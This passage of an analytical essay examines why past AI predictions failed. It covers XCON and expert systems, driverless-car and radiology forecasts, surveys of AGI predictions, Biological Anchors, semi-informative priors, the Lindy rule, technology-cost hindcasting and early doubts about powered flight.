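In the 1980s many people thought expert systems were the future of AI, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*. Japan began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build hardware and software for "knowledge information processing", which the planners expected to be a major use of computers in the 1990s. American companies took up expert systems at about the same time.

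Much of the evidence for these hopes came from one expert system, R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation renamed XCON. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of computer components, so most orders were unique. Some lacked essential parts, and others included incompatible ones. Digital had tried several times to automate the checking with ordinary software and failed. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University solved the problem with R1.

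An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts. XCON's rules were much more detailed than these two, but they worked in the same way:

- **Rule 1:** If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
- **Rule 2:** If a controller has no slot to go in, add a cabinet and put the controller there.

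Suppose a customer orders a disk drive without a controller, and the computer's main cabinet has no free slots.

1. The engine compares both rules with the order. Only Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller.
2. It compares them again. Rule 1 no longer applies, because the order now includes a controller. Rule 2 does apply, so the engine adds a cabinet.
3. Neither rule applies any more, and the engine stops.

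Programmers don't have to write the sequence of steps in advance, and they can extend the system by adding rules. If several rules apply at once, XCON's engine gives priority to one that depends on more details of the situation, so a rule for a special case can override a general one.

The first version of XCON took one person three months to build. In late 1979 experts checked its output on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* says that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* puts the savings at $25 million a year, while a University of Auckland course book says Digital claimed about $40 million, after spending many millions on development.

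XCON therefore did the job Digital wanted. But it needed far more rules than McDermott had expected.

| Date | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

In spring 1979 McDermott guessed that the program had about half the knowledge it needed. By September he had found that special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Even that was not enough, and from May to December 1980 staff at Digital's plants reported problems with about 40% of orders. About two-fifths of the reports came from input errors or misunderstandings. The rest, covering roughly 24% of orders, came from faults in the rules or the component data. McDermott's explanation was that the program had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the orders customers could place.

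Digital also kept changing its products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year. Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the system's most serious drawback. Polit, who worked at Digital, had already written in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and had warned against inflated expectations.

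In 1980, McDermott added major abilities to XCON with virtually no change to the existing rules. By 1987, XCON was becoming steadily harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language. It may have become harder to change partly because rules can affect each other. The number of possible pairs grows from about 31,000 with 250 rules to about 19 million with 6,200. Most pairs never interact, but anyone who changes a rule has to find the ones that do.

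Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could fail badly in situations just outside those their designers had in mind. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that the rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. If Digital had started selling a disk drive with a built-in controller, Rule 1 would have added a second controller and the program would have given no warning, though a human technician would probably have noticed the mistake.

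The Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) credits it with showing that engineers could use logic to design both machines and software, and that running many processors in parallel brought enormous gains. Critics complained that it led to no commercial products. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) replies that its purpose was basic research for the benefit of other countries as well as Japan. That is a fair answer, but the planners' forecast was still wrong, because logic-based knowledge processing did not become a major use of computers in the 1990s. Parallel processing later became essential to AI, on chips that do arithmetic for neural networks.

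The market for Lisp machines failed for a different reason. These were expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. Sales collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same programs about as well. This ruined the manufacturers, but it is weak evidence about expert systems, which customers could move to the cheaper computers. The software business also stayed small and its firms did not prosper, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, written by someone who worked with the AI companies of the 1980s.

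Expert systems stalled mainly because people had to supply all the knowledge by hand and keep it up to date. This was worthwhile for Digital because the task was narrow and mistakes were expensive. Other companies may have profited even more. Software Memories describes a 1984 conference at which a man from United Airlines said a pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year, though the author assumed the speaker had misspoken. A general system would have needed far more rules, including rules for the unwritten common sense that Mitchell describes. Expert systems are probably the clearest example of a local maximum in AI's history, because they made money and kept improving for years but never came close to general intelligence.

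### Driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2020, companies with working prototypes made many confident predictions about driverless cars.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's driverless-car project, wants his 11-year-old son not to need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
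| August 2016 | Ford will have cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride services in 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI, its driverless-car venture with Volkswagen, in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo will have up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of the start of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo was still far below a million trips a day in 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk expects more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

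These forecasts had real progress behind them. In 2004 the best vehicle in a US government desert race covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course, and a year later five vehicles finished a similar race. In 2015 Google sent a blind man on a ride through Austin with nobody else in the car. Google reported to California that its test cars handed control back to a human 0.8 times per thousand miles in 2015 and 0.2 times in 2016.

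Someone could have extrapolated from those reports that handovers would be as rare by 2021 as serious-injury crashes are for human drivers. On the kinds of street Waymo now uses, human drivers have such a crash about once every 4.8 million miles. Reaching that rate from one handover every 5,000 miles requires a 960-fold improvement, which takes five years at a factor of four per year. The calculation is crude, since most handovers would not have led to a crash. But it gives the same date as Ford's forecast, and it is much like the extrapolations people now make from METR's time horizons.

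Driverless services did eventually spread. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 American metropolitan areas where Waymo ran a commercial driverless service on 1 September 2026. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, it completed a state record of 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, though the cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

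The cars also seem to be much safer than human drivers on the streets they use. By June 2026, according to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from the 170.7 million that Chowdhry reported in *Waymo* (2026) for December 2025. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that the company has to file with the federal regulator and that outside researchers can check.

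Waymo employees have also published peer-reviewed studies. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports similar results from a later study of more than 56 million miles, including 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The cars' advantage over human drivers has therefore stayed roughly the same while their total mileage has grown 38-fold, though the methods of comparison have changed somewhat. All of these results are limited in scope, because the human benchmarks exclude freeways and, as analysts object in Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

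### Why rare situations take so long

Driving is mostly routine, and a prototype can soon handle the routine part. Most of the remaining work is handling a great many kinds of rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a truck.

Suppose there are ten kinds of difficult situation that each occur once every 1,000 miles, ten once every 10,000, ten once every 100,000, and ten once every million. A car that can't handle any of them fails about every 90 miles. Engineers then work through the groups, starting with the most common.

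| Rarest group the car can handle | Miles between failures | Miles needed to meet each kind in the next group once, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 |
| Once in 1,000 miles | 900 | 10,000 |
| Once in 10,000 miles | 9,100 | 100,000 |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 100,000 | 1 million |

Each step fixes ten kinds of situation and makes the car about ten times as reliable, but takes ten times as much driving as the step before. Reliability can therefore grow exponentially only if test driving does too. Simulators help mainly with situations that engineers have already seen or thought of.

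Proving that a car is safe has the same difficulty. To show with 95% confidence that a type of crash happens less than once in N miles, a company needs about 3N miles without one. For serious-injury crashes at the human rate, the requirement is about 14 million miles. For fatal crashes, which Americans have roughly once every 100 million miles, it is about 300 million, slightly more than Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. A major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

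XCON had a similar problem. It could handle simple orders after three months, but years later it was still receiving unfamiliar ones. Digital's engineers had to write a rule for each new case, while a driverless car's neural networks can learn from examples, which may also improve how they handle similar situations that weren't in their training. This may partly explain why driverless cars kept improving.

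### Plateau or delay

Driverless taxi services came to cities later than forecast. Progress seemed to have reached a plateau in 2022, when Ford closed Argo AI. Two years later, General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise, after one of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek.

The length of the delay depends on the forecast. Waymo opened its Phoenix service about a year after Urmson's target, but it missed its forecast of a million trips a day by about 2022 by a much wider margin. The figure in the title of Herger's article, four million trips a month, would be about 133,000 a day, less than a seventh of that forecast. Extrapolating from recent growth was also too optimistic, since eWeek expected a million rides a week by early 2026 and even Herger's figure comes to only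 about 930,000 a week in September.

It is harder to say whether there is also a limit to what the technology can do. Many people in 2016 imagined cars that would drive themselves almost anywhere, and Waymo's record does not show that its approach can achieve this at an acceptable cost. Still, driverless cars are a poor example for the argument that a stall means a method has failed. They fit the view that the trend is real but will take much longer than its promoters say.

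### Radiology

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outdo them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He based this forecast on deep learning's success at recognising images. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the argument seemed compelling at the time and that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

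Radiologists have done well since then. The Mayo Clinic had 400 of them in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts radiologists' average salary in 2025 at $571,000. One hospital's staff and an average salary don't show national employment trends, but neither figure suggests that hospitals have stopped needing radiologists.

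In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he said AI was making radiologists much more efficient and also more accurate.

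Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice to stop training radiologists. Employment figures are strong evidence against the advice but much weaker evidence about the prediction, because hospitals can need more radiologists even as AI gets better at reading scans. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo radiologist whose AI tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney scan. If radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans and AI halves that time, the same work needs 30% fewer of them. But if faster results lead doctors to order more scans and the total workload rises by 43%, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before.

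Capability probably fell short too, since Hinton conceded that he was wrong about the timing of image analysis. The rest of the error came from treating image analysis as the whole job. Radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result. The case is therefore a better warning about forecasts of job losses than about forecasts of AGI, because a system that could only analyze images would not be AGI by any common definition.

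### The causes compared

Most of the stalls since the 1950s had more than one cause, so several appear more than once in the table. Loss of funding is the hardest cause to separate from the others, because funders usually withdrew after the technology had disappointed them.

| Cause | Where it mattered | Would it hold back current systems? | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Chess; early vision and robotics | Probably not, if Moravec's estimate for the brain is roughly right | People who expect AGI soon, because this obstacle has largely gone |
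| Wrong method | The Logic Theorist and General Problem Solver; early machine translation; simple perceptrons; expert systems; the Fifth Generation | Not in the same way, because neural networks learn from examples, but they may have other limits | People who expect a local maximum, if they can identify such a limit |
| Misjudged difficulty | Simon and Newell's forecasts; translation; vision; driverless cars; radiology | Probably, because much of the evidence still comes from tasks with clear answers | People who accept the trend but expect AGI later |
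| Reliability | XCON's special cases; driverless cars | Yes, where mistakes are costly | People who expect a delay, since driverless cars kept improving |
| Money | The cuts after the ALPAC and Lighthill reports; Lisp machines; Argo AI and Cruise | Not while the boom lasts, but investors could withdraw | People who expect a delay |
| Adoption | Radiology | It would slow the effect on jobs, but not the growth of capability | People who expect AGI late, but only if their definition requires widespread use |

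## What a record of failed predictions is worth

People often cite failed forecasts of human-level AI without looking at why they failed. They argue that experts have been predicting it for seventy years and have always been wrong, so today's experts are probably wrong too. This could mean that forecasters have no skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, or that AGI will take a very long time to invent. The two claims need different evidence, because forecasters with no skill could name dates that are too late as easily as too early.

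### The collected predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For example, he took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. But about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 labelled expert and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs and that newer predictions could easily share the biases of the failed ones.

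Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to predict AGI poorly, because psychological research had found that experts judge well when they repeat a task many times and soon find out whether they were right. Nobody who predicts AGI gets that kind of practice. The data did not support the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

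The comparison between experts and amateurs was a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016), Katja Grace explained that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument might not get that label, while a journalist who relied on experts could. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, and Armstrong redid the count using four groups.

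| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts seem to differ. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. That doesn't show which group is right, because people who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it.

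AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI from the data, which left 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who volunteered a prediction in public named dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys. The famous predictions are therefore a biased sample of what researchers believed. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All six predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole set, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Predictions from before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead.

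The joke that AI is always twenty years away is therefore partly true of public predictions but less true of the surveys. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median prediction in the 1972 survey of computer scientists at fifty years, compared with twenty to forty in most later surveys. The 1972 figure is rough because the survey apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years.

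None of these counts can provide a meaningful success rate. Until AGI exists, every predicted arrival date that has passed is a failure, however good the reasoning behind it was. The record up to 2026 would consist entirely of failures whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 200 years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check how well forecasters' stated confidence matches their results.

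### Errors in both directions

Forecasts of intermediate steps test skill better, and changes in the dates people predict give some indication of how stable their judgments are. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), combined forecasts of human-level AI moved later after 2016, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. They then moved earlier again. Sarma and colleagues note that the median in the largest survey of researchers moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023.

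Some individuals' forecasts have moved much further. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for predicting some of the earliest dates, gave a 30% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040. His colleague Eli Lifland (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, tentatively translates this into a median of about 2070.

In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made forecasts that soon looked too low. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. One doubling in the remaining ten months would bring the horizon to her median, and a doubling every four months would bring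 it to about 68 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she guessed that it would pass 100 hours.

Cotra's forecast quickly looked wrong, but measurements have not established that it was. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may have been much closer to the old trend than the central estimate suggests. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to score the forecast properly. Still, Cotra had good reason to revise it. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

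*AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction by predicting progress that was too fast for 2025. Two of its authors first measured actual progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, at which two years of its events would take about three years and one month. But its forecasts were apparently too slow for 2026, because the group did not expect the speed-up it later inferred from METR's investigation of Anthropic.

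Whether a forecast is too early or too late may depend partly on what it predicts. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the forecasts for driverless cars were too early, and both required AI to work reliably in the real world. Cotra's forecast was about a test of software tasks, and it looks too late. These are only a few well-known cases, and *AI 2027* does not clearly belong to either group, but they suggest that forecasters can be too cautious about test scores and still be too optimistic about AGI.

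### Biological Anchors

Cotra also wrote the most influential AGI forecast of the early 2020s, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy known as Biological Anchors. She estimated how much computation training AGI would take and when developers could afford it. The "anchors" were guesses based on biology. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation animal brains had performed during evolution. Her weighted average of the estimates gave a median date in the early 2050s.

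Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks she was right about several things that critics doubted, including that computation would drive progress and that spending would grow enormously. Her largest error was in the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, to which she had given little attention. She expected a gain of about 30% a year, but later estimates put it at about 200%. Effective compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

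Alexander describes the distance between the AI of 2020 and AGI in this model as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Covering that distance takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's model was more complicated, but the calculation shows that changing the growth rate alone can move the answer by a decade.

Cotra's low estimate came mainly from a study of an image-recognition task. About every 16 months, researchers had halved the computation needed to match a 2012 result, a gain of about 68% a year. She reduced that rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for AGI, which nobody has trained. That was reasonable, but later work found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Even the unadjusted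 figure would have been far too low. In the simplified calculation above, it would have reduced the 22 years only to about 18.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's result, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted other numbers until the date sounded respectable again. Alexander replied that she had little choice because she had relied on essentially the only suitable study. The commenter pointed out that Cotra later shortened her timeline by changing about five other parts of the model, which suggests that she had some room to choose. The exchange doesn't establish her motives, but it shows why a detailed model may constrain its author less than it appears to.

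Nobody can yet say the date in Biological Anchors was wrong, because AGI has not arrived. Alexander judges it against current forecasts. Updating the model with measured growth rates gives 2030, but the updated version may also contain mistakes. The report's growth rates and its confidence in them are clearer failures. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median in Alexander's review. Marius Hobbhahn, an early critic, had warned that she used fixed numbers for important quantities when she should have used ranges.

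### What seventy years without AGI implies

Whatever anyone predicted, each year of failed attempts to build AGI makes it a little more likely that the problem is hard. Tom Davidson estimated how much more likely in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when the field began, and knew only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not yet been built.

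In the simplest version, this person treats each year as one attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

Here p is the chance that the person originally gave to the first year. If p was 1 in 300, the chance falls to 1 in 301 after one failure and 1 in 370 after seventy. Combining the chances over the next k years gives

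k / (1/p + n + k − 1)

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession corresponds to p = 1/2. It assumes that every yearly success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the start. With 70 failed years since 1956, the rule gives a chance of AGI within the next ten years of 10 / (2 + 70 + 9), or 12.3%. The table compares this with the results for lower starting values.

| Chance given to the first year | Chance of AGI in the next ten years | Chance, as seen in 1956, of 70 years without AGI |
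|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 59% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 93% |

Laplace's rule starts from an unreasonably optimistic assumption. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which is higher than even most optimists would have claimed. The decades without AGI since then are strong evidence against that assumption. Someone who had considered a first-year chance of 1 in 2 and one of 1 in 300 equally plausible should now give the 1 in 2 figure less than 2% of the weight.

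The same failure lowers the estimate much less for anyone who expected a long wait. If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance of AGI within ten years was 3.2% in 1956 and is 2.6% now. Seventy years without AGI lowered the estimate by only 0.6 percentage points, from a figure that was already low. Davidson therefore argues that the failure so far is not strong evidence that AGI is unlikely soon. A very low estimate has to come mainly from a belief that inventions of this kind usually take centuries, or from evidence outside the framework.

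He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on what one might expect of an ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build. He admitted that this choice was subjective and affected the answer more than any other. The definition of an attempt also mattered. With his central assumptions, counting calendar years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting work by researchers gave 8% and counting growth in computation gave 15%, because he expected both to grow fast enough to add many more attempts in the coming years. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

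A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a LessWrong post explaining the report, called the framework useless because AI research had no clear first attempt to which anyone could assign a probability. The objection is fair insofar as nobody can measure that probability. But people who argue from seventy years of failure also assume something about how hard AGI looked at the start, and they have to state that assumption to use the formula.

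The framework's more serious limitation is that it excludes evidence about how capable AI has become and how fast it is improving. The person in isolation has never heard of ChatGPT, for example. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately and presented the result as a starting point for people to revise. Anyone who quotes the result today as a complete forecast ignores nearly everything the two sides disagree about.

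### The Lindy rule and the choice of reference class

A similar rule also supports the argument from trajectory. According to the Lindy rule, a process about which nothing else is known will last, at the median, as long again as it has lasted so far. The reasoning is that an observer who comes across the process at a random moment has a 50% chance of being in the first half of its life. More generally, the chance that a process of age T ends within the next t years is

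t / (T + t)

Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, applies the rule to AI scaling, which he dates from 2019. After seven years, the chance that the trend ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%. He is answering people who say that every exponential eventually flattens, which is true but is no reason to expect this one to flatten now.

A sceptic can apply the same rule to the period without AGI. After 70 years, the chance that this period ends within the next ten is 10/80, or 12.5%. This is almost the same as Laplace's figure because the two formulas differ only by 1 in the denominator.

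The conflict is clearer when both estimates cover the same four years. The rule gives a 64% chance that scaling continues for at least four more years when applied to the trend, but only a 5.4% chance that AGI arrives in that time when applied to the absence of AGI. Both figures can be right only if four more years of scaling would have no more than about an 8.5% chance of producing AGI. Anyone who thinks four years would probably be enough has to reject at least one of them.

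The starting date matters too. If the relevant trend began with deep learning in 2012, the chance that it ends within two years is 12.5%. If the relevant trend is the faster growth in METR's time horizons since the start of 2024, the chance is about 40%. Sceptics can also choose their starting date. If computers before 2000 were too slow for AGI, the earlier failures are weak evidence about its prospects now. Counting from 2000 raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 12.5% to 28%.

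The answer therefore depends mostly on the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws a probability. Choosing it well requires knowledge about hardware, methods, and what AGI would need. Forecasters who have that knowledge are no longer in the ignorance for which the Lindy rule was designed. Alexander acknowledges that understanding the process is better, and offers the rule as a default for people who refuse to model it. His challenge is a good one for anyone who says the trend will end soon without giving a reason. It doesn't affect people who expect the trend to continue but deny that it measures the abilities AGI needs.

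Alexander also lists forecasters who expected a trend to flatten too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. A team that fitted an S-curve to METR's data in early 2026 made a similar mistake. But he chose these cases to illustrate one kind of error. Someone else could list people who extended a trend too far, as Henry Adams did with coal.

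### How well past technology trends predicted the future

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by hindcasting. They take historical data on many technologies, forecast using only the data available in some earlier year, and compare the forecasts with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles, performed best. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, came close behind.

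The two formulas are less independent than they appear. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later hindcasting study, found that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two extrapolations of the same technology is therefore only weak evidence for either.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to estimate how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. A shock is permanent, so next year's change starts from wherever this year's ended. In the basic version of the model, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

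K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of a typical yearly shock, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the square root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it exceeds the first when the forecast covers more years than the data.

When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, ten-year forecasts have about five times the error of one-year forecasts, and twenty-year forecasts about nine times. These are errors in the logarithm, so they compound. If the typical one-year error is a factor of 1.1, the typical error is a factor of about 1.6 after ten years and 2.4 after twenty. Errors grow faster if a year of unusually rapid change tends to be followed by another, which Farmer and Lafond allow for in a fuller version of the model.

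Nagy and colleagues also found that errors grow with the forecast's length, though they measured this differently. According to their abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year.

Trends sometimes break, and Farmer and Lafond's tests include the resulting errors. They found that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For example, the inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Using data from all 53 technologies, they estimated only about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Expert forecasts have sometimes been much less accurate. For several decades, they underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by roughly a factor of three.

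Technologies also differ in whether they improve at all. Solar modules became much cheaper, but nuclear power in the United States became two or three times as expensive, and the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years. The hindcasts are therefore a reason to take an established rate of progress seriously, but not to expect progress in every technology.

Studies of technology costs give moderate support to extending METR's trend by a few years. If time horizons behaved like these costs, the error of a four-year forecast would be only about a fifth larger with three years of data than with seven. But the studies tested prices, not the length of tasks that a machine can complete. They also covered technologies that already existed, such as solar modules, so they didn't test predictions of when a new technology would be invented.

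Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish between "grind", which is progress through a great deal of work and money, and "insight", which depends on a new idea. People can often forecast grind reasonably well. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come, as with an unsolved problem in mathematics, and nobody knows which insights are missing for AGI. Consistent with this, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that *MIT Technology Review* did poorly at picking breakthroughs. The paper suggests that watching for rapid, measurable improvement in components such as computer chips might work better. That advice helps people who expect AGI soon only if most of the remaining work is grind.

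## The invention of the aeroplane and other precedents

Studies of past cost trends can't show when a new kind of machine will first work, so people who argue about AGI often turn to individual inventions, especially the aeroplane. People who expect AGI soon point out that eminent scientists dismissed flying machines shortly before one flew. Sceptics answer that better aeroplanes would never have reached the Moon. Both sides usually simplify the history.

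### What Kelvin and Newcomb said

The physicist Lord Kelvin supposedly declared that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but the original quotation is hard to find. The forum user Mr. Miskatonic, in *The Wright Flyer*, complained that only one of Kelvin's many supposed remarks about flight came with a source. That remark is in a letter to Baden Baden-Powell, a British officer who, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, was trying to revive the Aeronautical Society. In the wording that Quotewise reproduces, Kelvin had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". This shows a low opinion of the experiments of the 1890s, but it doesn't claim that the laws of physics forbid flight. In a 1902 newspaper interview, he reportedly said more bluntly that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful.

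His exception for balloons was sensible. In 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize by steering a powered airship three and a half miles and back in half an hour, according to an account reproduced by Today in Science History.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb is a better example of an expert who was wrong, because he gave his reasons. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he argued mainly from geometry. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and Newcomb expected the first successful one to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine able to carry a person would require "some new metal or some new force".

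The geometry is correct, but it doesn't rule out large aeroplanes. A wing's lift grows with its area and with the square of its speed. For a machine of size l, weight grows as l³ and wing area as l², so the speed V needed to stay up follows

V² ∝ l³ / l² = l

A machine twice as large therefore has to fly √2 times as fast, or 41% faster. If drag remains the same fraction of weight, it also needs 41% more power per pound. A better engine or shape can make up for this handicap. Newcomb knew that speed could substitute for wing area, but he thought the speed would kill the pilot, because nobody had explained how to slow down and land without falling.

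He made that argument in a second article, which Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He reprinted much of it in a 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. There he conceded that people in the twentieth century might discover natural forces that would carry them between continents. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that inventors could escape the geometrical law by changing the design as the machine grew. But he thought it had been proved that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" would make a practical flying machine.

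Newcomb's claim was conditional, as his defenders point out, but it was still wrong. The Wrights flew with spruce, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which existed when he wrote. *They Wouldn't Believe* lists Newcomb's authority among the reasons Americans dismissed reports of the Wrights' flights.

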